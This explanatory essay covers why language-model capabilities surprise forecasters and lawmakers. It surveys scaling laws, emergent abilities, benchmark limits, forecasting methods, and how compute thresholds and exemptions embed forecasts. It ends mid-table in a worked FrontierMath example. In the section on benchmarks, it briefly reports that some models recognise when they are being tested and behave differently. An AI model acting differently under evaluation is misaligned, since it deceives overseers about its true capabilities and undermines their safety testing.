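# Capability surprises in language models and how policy can allow for them

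## What a capability surprise is and why rules depend on forecasts

In December 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced early test results for a new language model, o3. The model achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had thought out of reach. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which 96 experts reviewed the research. His team had stopped writing on 5 December, before the announcement, so he added a note about o3 at the front before the report came out in January.

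A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions and working computer code. A *capability surprise* occurs when such a model does a task much earlier or later than informed people had forecast, or does a task they had not considered. Fast progress is not a surprise if experts forecast it, so o3's result would not have been one if they had expected it. The same event can also surprise a legislature but not the engineers who built the model.

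The o3 ability came early, but other abilities appear without anyone having asked about them. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a policy memo from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes overall performance, which rises along a predictable curve as developers add computing power and data, from individual abilities. The fitted formula for that curve is called a *scaling law*. Developers cannot, however, list in advance which new abilities a larger model will have. Some are *emergent abilities*, which are near zero in smaller models and abruptly present in larger ones. A change in how people use a model can have a similar effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, give the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step.

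An ability can also arrive late. People have expected household robots for decades, and in February 2026 Bengio and his co-writers still put housework among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. (The same list had mathematics problems that need novel insight, an entry that AI systems overturned before the year was out.)

### How developers make and test a language model

A language model gets its abilities from training rather than from code written line by line. The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units with connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed it text from across the internet and have it predict the next word. When it errs, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Training compute* is the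 total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and for the largest models it had probably passed 10²⁶ by 2025. Predicting the next word is only a stand-in for what developers want. They discover what else the network has learned, such as chemistry, French or programming, by testing it afterwards.

*Post-training* is the further training after that first large run. Developers may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters can grade the outputs, and in mathematics and programming software often can too, because the answers are checkable. *Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses while it answers or works on a task. A reasoning model uses a lot of it to write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers also surround models with software that supplies a memory,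 a web browser or control of a computer. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is an *agent*.

A model's abilities can still change after its main training run ends. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. A forecaster who tracked only the size of those runs would have missed much of that progress.

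Researchers mostly rely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a model can do. During 2025, the best models went from about 5% correct to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over a hundred fields. They were already above 90% on an older benchmark of undergraduate examinations. That benchmark had reached *saturation*, which means the best models score so near the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart and need a harder one.

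Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. A high score partly reflects memory if the test questions were in the model's training data, and tidy test tasks leave out many of the complications of real work. A low score may miss an ability that a different prompt, more inference compute or better tools would bring out. Some models also now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. It is therefore very hard to show with confidence that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, which is often what a regulator wants to know.

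### How a rule contains a forecast

Lawmakers have to write AI rules that are meant to last for years, even though the technology changes within months. Each of their usual legal tools relies on an assumption about what models will be able to do.

People who draft a list of risky AI uses, such as screening job applicants, assume that each system has a purpose, that the seller knows it, and that the list covers the dangerous purposes. A *general-purpose AI model*, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks, has no single purpose, so European lawmakers had to rewrite the Act midway through the legislative process.

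A *compute threshold* is a rule that applies to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Its drafters rely on a forecast that dangerous abilities will continue to accompany large training runs. Bengio and colleagues point out that inference compute makes this forecast less reliable, because developers can now improve a model's performance without training it further. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes the forecast less reliable. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

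An exemption, such as one for small models or for research, rests on the forecast that whatever it covers will stay harmless. This forecast is easy to overlook because it isn't written in the law. If a list of regulated uses is too broad, the affected companies complain, but if an exemption is too broad, nobody is required to report anything, and the mistake may be discovered only after an accident.

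Even a rule that waits for evidence depends on a forecast. Under a *capability trigger*, also known as an if-then commitment, a stated test result or ability sets off a stated duty, such as adding safeguards before release. Whoever writes the rule doesn't have to guess when the ability will arrive, but must still guess that the tests will catch it in time.

This problem predates AI. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set a series of increasingly strict requirements for states with too much ozone in their air. It tied them all to the standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, and assumed that standard would stay fixed, even though the Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to review it every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way it was measured. The requirements no longer made sense, and a great deal of litigation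 followed.

AI capabilities can advance considerably while a bill is under way, because major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For software tasks at 80% success, Bengio and colleagues put it at about half an hour in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. If a statute takes four years from first draft until its first duties apply, the time horizon would double almost seven times at that pace. It would grow by a factor of about 116, from half an hour to 58 hours, which is more than a working week. The trend may not hold, and the test tasks are neater than real software work. Even at half the pace, though, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about eleven.

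The safety report's writers issued an extra update within a year of the 2025 edition because they had decided that the field moved too fast for one report a year.

### The Collingridge dilemma, the pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

Scholars worried about controlling new technologies long before language models existed. The best-known statement of the problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to control, he argued, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The slowness is partly political, because firms and users gain a stake in the technology as it spreads and resist changes to it.

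Regulators have controlled some new technologies well, so the argument fails if taken strictly to mean that control is hopeless. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the problem is not a true dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, is more useful here because it separates the cases regulators have handled well from the hard ones. Regulators have done well where a new technology brought familiar hazards. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where the risks are hard to calculate but a fairly small number of competent organisations run standardised systems, and engineers can build in several layers of backup. The hard cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

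General-purpose models look like one of the hard cases for knowledge. For control, they have something in common with reactors, because few organisations can pay the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading system from scratch. But that advantage is fragile, because distillation spreads abilities to cheaper models, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

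The *pacing problem* is the complaint that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts do. One cause is that lawmakers write statutes as if circumstances won't change, as Congress did with ozone. Another is that the institutions have slowed, as agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend a new rule in court. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) also lists growing government dysfunction as a cause. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, appeal judges in 2001 ruled on conduct that was six years old, in a market that had since changed.

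The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. The pacing problem can affect even a parliament with a perfect forecast, because it might need five years to act. Faster procedure helps with that, but a parliament that could legislate overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to enact. For this second problem, Collingridge recommended, among other things, keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct.

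The International AI Safety Reports describe a version called the *evidence dilemma*, which concerns the choice an official faces today. In the 2025 edition, the main danger of waiting was that abilities might jump suddenly, leaving society unprepared or mitigation impossible. The danger of acting early was that measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition puts more emphasis on how long evidence takes to collect and assess while the models keep improving. It also adds that a poor measure adopted early may become entrenched. This brings the dilemma closer to Collingridge's, although here the rule, as well as the technology, becomes harder to change over time.

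The dilemma arises because people know more about the inputs to AI progress than about the abilities that will result. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) recorded no consensus on how to forecast progress, and its experts variously thought that slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances were possible. By 2026 the inputs were fairly well documented. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models had been growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. It was still unclear what abilities these inputs would produce. Bengio and colleagues set out scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. They report that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific abilities will appear, and disagree about how unpredictable the jumps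 are.

Companies hold some of the missing evidence. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their unreleased models perform, while outsiders mostly do not. The 2026 report lists such *evidence gaps* chapter by chapter, which is its biggest departure from the two older ideas. Collingridge assumed that everyone shares the same early ignorance. But if a developer already has test results, a disclosure rule can let everyone else learn them sooner.

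Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. In May 2024 the interim report's experts saw no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks, and no strong evidence that existing systems posed a biological weapons risk. During 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminal and state-associated groups were also using AI in cyberattacks that year. Being unable to rule out a danger is much weaker than demonstrating it, but an official who had treated the 2024 findings as settled would have been out of date within about a year.

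### What the two errors cost

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner borrow two terms from testing. A false negative is a case where warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. A regulatory false positive is a rule against a risk that is minor or does not exist.

False positives can last a long time. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Its drafters believed carcinogens were rare, but scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held them to the text until Congress changed it in 1996. An AI rule produces the same kind of error when an ability arrives later than forecast, because the rule takes effect before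 the danger exists. Such a rule could delay useful systems in medicine or research and take up the time of regulators who have other dangers to watch.

According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, the European agency's study of 88 alleged false alarms found only four clear ones. Others were unresolved or had never led to regulation. The count is weak evidence about AI, since the cases concerned environmental and health hazards.

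False negatives draw less political attention. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are delayed and spread over many. Those who will bear the harm may not know it yet, and they have no lobby. For pollution, late controls have often worked tolerably. They came after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they could still catch up because most of the damage built up gradually and did not become irreversible. But if an AI model gives practical help with a pathogen, or its developer has already put it online for download, a late rule can affect only the next model.

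## What training experiments can and cannot predict

Before an expensive training run, developers want to predict how the model will perform. They train a series of small, cheap models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. This method works very well for estimating the error a model makes in predicting text, but much less well for estimating the abilities a lawmaker would ask about, such as whether the model can break into a computer network.

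### The scaling law

Developers forecast a model's *loss* better than any other quantity. A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that they kept out of the training data. Some report *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss and so carries the same information.

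In its simplest form the scaling law is

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name a novelist will give the next character. The rest of the loss is removable. The positive number a sets how large the removable part is, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers find L∞, a and b by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. Ten times as much compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−b), whatever the starting point.

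*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These returns are poor, but forecasters can still predict them because they are very regular.

The formula assumes that developers enlarge the model and its training data together. Researchers at Anthropic compare the inputs to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where adding more of the others does little if one runs short.

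The loss falls smoothly mainly because it is an average. A model may learn to add two numbers quite suddenly, but that skill affects only a tiny share of tokens, and thousands of small jumps at different moments add up to a smooth decline. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a hypothesis about the curve's shape on this idea. They proposed that a network learns skills as separate units, beginning with those that text requires most often. Each new skill would then be rarer than the last and lower the average loss by less.

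The floor on a model's average prediction error is hard to estimate in advance, and the Anthropic researchers thought that important abilities might well appear as models slowly approach it. A very small drop in the average error could come from better predictions of rare, difficult passages, such as the decisive line of a proof.

A fitted curve also applies only to the training method it was fitted to. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave the same gain as using 12 times as much compute, and improvements in model design gave the same gain as using 3.7 times as much. The models were tiny, and Patel and Han measured scores on fairly easy tests instead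 of loss. Still, a forecaster in 2019 with exactly the right formula for that year's training method would have been badly wrong by 2025.

### Why a predictable loss leaves abilities unpredictable

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a model's overall performance is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Most later work responds to this contrast. They reasoned that a particular task is a tiny part of everything the model might write, and performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. They compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day.

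Their clearest example was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. They also cited DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions where guessing scores 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The third example was a group of Google models that write computer programs. When their size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13%, though it had changed very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

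The addition result is the strongest of these. The Gopher comparison uses models that differ nearly fiftyfold in size, so performance may have improved gradually at the sizes in between. A model that succeeds at writing programs 13% of the time still fails on most attempts.

Abilities can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to test for them. To show this, the Anthropic team asked its own language models, which were built for conversation, to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program called COMPAS had already scored. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. It was also biased. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones (for COMPAS the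 ratio was 1.92). The researchers thought nobody should use a language model this way, and they warned that the data were flawed. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with model size, so the surprise didn't depend on a sudden jump in ability.

Companies still have a strong motive to build such models, because a developer that can calculate in advance the loss a model will reach on a given budget can treat a huge training run as an ordinary investment.

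The team therefore recommended that governments subsidise computing for universities. The largest models cost a few million dollars each, far less than a particle accelerator, but hardly anyone outside industry could afford to study them. The team said developers should *red-team* their models, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and should publish how they do it. Funders should pay for tools that search for unknown abilities, since a fixed test covers only the abilities its designers had in mind. The team also wanted experiments with new forms of oversight, including bodies that could publicly censure a developer, and government monitoring of models already in use. Finally, it asked for a systematic study of how often abrupt jumps occur, on which kinds of task, and whether anything gives warning of them. It had no count, but its impression was that jumps happened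 on a minority of tasks and were not especially rare.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the best-known test of these forecasts. OpenAI fitted the scaling law, including its floor, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from that run. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss matched the forecast almost exactly.

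OpenAI then tried to forecast an ability, GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems whose answers software can check. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it forecast the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI showed only the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very close. The other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

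OpenAI registered this forecast before training finished, so it deserves some credit, but the conditions were favorable. The method needs problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero gives no trend to extend. It therefore can't predict a dangerous ability that small models lack altogether.

The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, had collected tasks on which larger models do worse. One task, hindsight neglect, describes a person who takes a foolish bet and happens to win, and the model must classify the decision as good or bad. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, apparently because they based their answers on the bet's outcome. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but it got essentially every question right. OpenAI acknowledged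 that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "emergent abilities" to those that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. The paper collects examples from several companies' models, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and transliterating from a phonetic alphabet.

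In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that sudden jumps in ability come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities they counted on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest. When they rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many digits would need changing, the sudden rise became gradual. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

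Suppose an answer takes 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^20. The table also gives figures for shorter and longer tasks.

| Chance of getting each step right | Whole task, 5 steps | Whole task, 20 steps | Whole task, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
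| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 61% |

A model whose success rate per step improves steadily from 0.80 to 0.99 goes from almost never finishing a 20-step task to usually finishing it, without any sudden change inside the model.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true success rate of 1% scores zero on a 50-question test about 60% of the time, so researchers record no ability. Schaeffer and his colleagues used more test questions and found that some of the small models that had seemed to fail completely were doing better than chance.

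The two camps disagree less than the titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, and that the loss on correct answers often improved in small models while their scores stayed flat. The two camps still disagree about whether a smoother score would have let anyone predict the jump.

A regulator cares about the whole task. If the 20 steps make up a cyberattack, an agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right fails seven times out of eight, while one with a 99% chance usually succeeds. Gradual improvement in the model can therefore cause a real jump in danger. A per-step score could still give useful warning, because it starts rising while whole-task success is close to zero.

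This warning is imprecise, though. Even a very good forecast of the per-step rate, such as 95% give or take two percentage points, implies a success rate anywhere from 23% to 54% on the 20-step task. The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. If a model gets 19 steps right 99% of the time but the last one only 5% of the time, its average per step is 94%. The formula then predicts a 31% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 4%. If one training improvement fixes the hard step, whole-task success rises to about 82%, while the per-step average rises by only about five percentage points. For agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, the formula underestimates success.

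Someone also has to choose the smooth score before the ability appears. Schaeffer and his co-authors looked for gradual progress in abilities they already knew had appeared. A regulator would need to know the task, break it into parts and measure those parts in smaller models.

### Why multiple-choice scores stayed hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice questions are also hard to predict, even though the questions have no long chain of steps. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from raw output to final score, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer tracks compute closely. This relationship weakens when the calculation compares that probability with those of the other listed options,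 and weakens again when it reduces the comparison to right or wrong.

Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to forecast because they also depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong one 0.25, so it scores a point. A larger model gives the correct option 0.40 and the wrong one 0.45, so it scores nothing, although it has become better at predicting the correct answer. To forecast the score, a researcher must also forecast how much probability a few particular wrong answers will receive as models grow.

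Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often forecasts of individual tasks work in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 39% of the 46 tasks they examined followed the expected smooth relation between loss and score. On others, scores were noisy, stayed flat, changed abruptly or got worse with scale. Seemingly harmless changes in the set-up, such as the text used to measure the loss, could change the trend for the same task.

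Krajewski and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of training text to model size, and found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. Forecasting the score directly from compute also worked better than the usual method of forecasting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because the errors from those two steps add up.

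Both findings depend on who controls the experiment. Krajewski's team knew the training recipe and kept it constant, as a developer can within one project. Lourie's team compared results across different set-ups, which is much closer to a regulator's position. A regulator sees models from many companies and rarely learns how the companies made them.

### The forecasting methods of 2026

In 2026, several groups tried to improve on forecasts made by fitting a curve to a few scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including Lourie, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of looking for a single formula. They trained it on data from 144 training runs, which covered models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 bodies of text. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, the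 network predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. The standard S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The formula's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones. The network also gave a range for each forecast that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and it did so 77.6% of the time. Few AI forecasts are this well calibrated. But these models were small, and predicting the rest of a training run that has already started is much easier than predicting how a model will perform before its training begins.

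Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a signal in models that can't yet solve a task. They gave each model an expert's written solution and recorded how well it predicted each successive token. A model that can't produce a proof may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the earlier ones. They combined 80 measures built from these records and tested the method on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks, holding out two benchmarks each time to check the result.

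The combined measure put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The correlation for ordinary loss on web text was only 0.36, which suggests that loss is a poor way to compare different companies' models. In a separate experiment, the team forecast accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. However, a regulator who knows only that one model is better than another at biology still doesn't know whether either is dangerous.

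*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) most directly addresses the problem of small models that score zero. The researchers make the test easier by degrees. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution, in another it sees the whole solution with some words masked, and in a third a stronger model helps choose each token. Small models that fail the real test pass some of the easier versions, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. Adding help affects accuracy much as increasing model size does, so the researchers fit one curve to both and use it to forecast how a large model will score without help.

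They tested this method on a series of models trained with between 3×10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The third version of the method predicted this score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models with a tenth of the largest model's compute only reduced the error to 12 points.

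Across this series and several families of post-trained models, with harder benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the team concentrated on cases where some models score zero and others don't, which is where a standard curve is weakest. A regulator could still find the method useful for measuring how much help a small model needs with a task it can't do alone. But testers need a worked solution, and for the version with the best result they also need a stronger model, and they would have neither for an ability that nobody has thought of.

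Post-training varies from company to company, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well the best post-trained models do for a given amount of pre-training compute. They gathered existing scores for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they then estimated the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

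To test whether the line lasts, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but in mathematics the line kept moving up. The four periods ran only to March 2025, the later ones lasted just three months each, and the team compared models only within a range of compute it had already seen. A line that holds for one quarter is some help to a company planning its next model, but a line used in a statute would need to hold for years.

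In the same study, base models scored close to the best post-trained models on knowledge questions but far below them in mathematics and instruction-following, so a test of the base model can miss much of what post-training adds. Agents depend heavily on post-training, so forecasting their abilities from a base model should be even harder. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to help with long agent tasks, but so far they have made forecasts only for mathematics and examination questions.

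### When the loss left its trend

Researchers on every side of these disputes treated loss as the predictable part. In November 2026, OpenAI published its own loss figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and base shared safety standards on it. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

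Pretraining loss and ability are only loosely connected. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart but differed little in their pretraining. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. One of these was o3, whose test result surprised Bengio in December 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3 a capability score of 149 and the older GPT-4o a score of 127, a gain that could not have been predicted from pretraining loss alone because it was roughly the same for both models.

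In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studies reasoning models that anyone can download. He estimates that among those with equal base perplexity, scores on a composite index of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as they did among the best of these models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading companies' closed models.

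Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, responded in December with his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

OpenAI has released figures in which its models' pretraining loss starts to fall faster in early 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that month the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year.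 Afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

According to the formula, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by a constant proportion, so each year's fall should be a little smaller than the last. For the fall to become seven times larger with a, b and L∞ unchanged, compute would have to grow more than seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A company that had been multiplying its compute by five every year would have to start multiplying it by at least 78,000. It is far more likely that the recipe improved or that the slow years were unusual.

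In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter argues for the second explanation and, in part, the first (gw, 2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. A model known as Spud, from around March 2026, then incorporated two years of research progress at once, and larger runs followed using computing power that the company had not yet exploited. The commenter is not certain of this account but considers it the leading explanation. It fits the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If it is right, the early slope understates the normal rate of progress, and part of the sevenfold figure reflects catching up.

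The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small, and Toby Ord, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it. He also reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, well before the curve bent in February 2026, so it is a poor explanation for the bend.

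Broad capability measures showed no matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note from 5 December that offers an explanation only as a hypothesis. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model might not raise test scores as much as its loss would suggest. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

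## Extrapolating trends in test scores

A forecaster can also plot the best test scores against their dates and extend the trend, without considering how the models were made. More compute, better data and new kinds of post-training all raise scores, and the forecaster assumes only that their combined effect will continue at the same pace. A regulator can use this method because it requires published scores, not a company's training recipe. But a forecaster can't tell from the trend when one of its causes will run out or a new one will arrive.

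### Why scores call for log-odds

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve over time. Weak models solve only a few unusually easy questions, so the score rises slowly from zero. It rises fastest when models become able to solve questions of typical difficulty, and slows when only the hardest are left. A straight line drawn through the steep part eventually exceeds the maximum possible score of 100%.

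Forecasters avoid this by extending the *log-odds* of the score instead. If s is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are

ln(s/(1 − s))

Scores of 50%, 73% and 88% have log-odds of 0, 1 and 2, so equal steps in log-odds correspond to increases of 23 and then 15 percentage points in the score. The essay *General capability* uses the same three percentages, as chances of beating a rival on a mathematics test, to illustrate equal steps in ability.

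The justification comes from item response theory, a statistical method for designing exams. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses it in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) to put models that took different tests on one scale. In this theory, the log-odds that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b are a(θ − b), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises by the same amount each month, the log-odds rise in a straight line. This is only approximately true for a whole test with questions of mixed difficulty.

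The method needs care at both ends of the scale. A score of zero has no log-odds, so a forecaster can't extend a trend from a test on which every model scores zero. At the top, faulty questions may make a score of 100% impossible. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, are flawed. If 10% of the questions were impossible, a score of 81% would be 90% of the achievable maximum. When Epoch AI knows the ceiling and the score from guessing, it rescales the results between those two limits before fitting its curve.

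### A worked example: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check. The best score was 2% in late 2024, when a public survey on AI progress opened, and 24% a few weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI puts the best score at 40.7% for the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives 94% for September 2026.

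These four scores may not come from exactly the same test. Epoch AI's data include a set of FrontierMath problems dated 28 February 2025, which is later than the first two scores. Epoch AI also lists Tiers 1–3 separately from Tier 4, the hardest problems. If the mix of problems changed, some of the apparent progress came from that change. The calculation below assumes that the scores are comparable, so it is better evidence about extrapolation as a method than about models' mathematical ability.

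Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wanted to predict the score for mid-September 2026, eight and a half months later. The score had risen from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, an increase of 3.52 in log-odds, from −3.89 to −0.38. At the same rate, the log-odds would rise by another 2.49, to 2.11, which corresponds to a score of 89%. The table shows this forecast with three others.

| Starting score | Log-odds line | Straight line |
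|---|---|---|
| 2% (survey opens) | 89% | 68% |
| 24% (after o3) | 54% | 53% |

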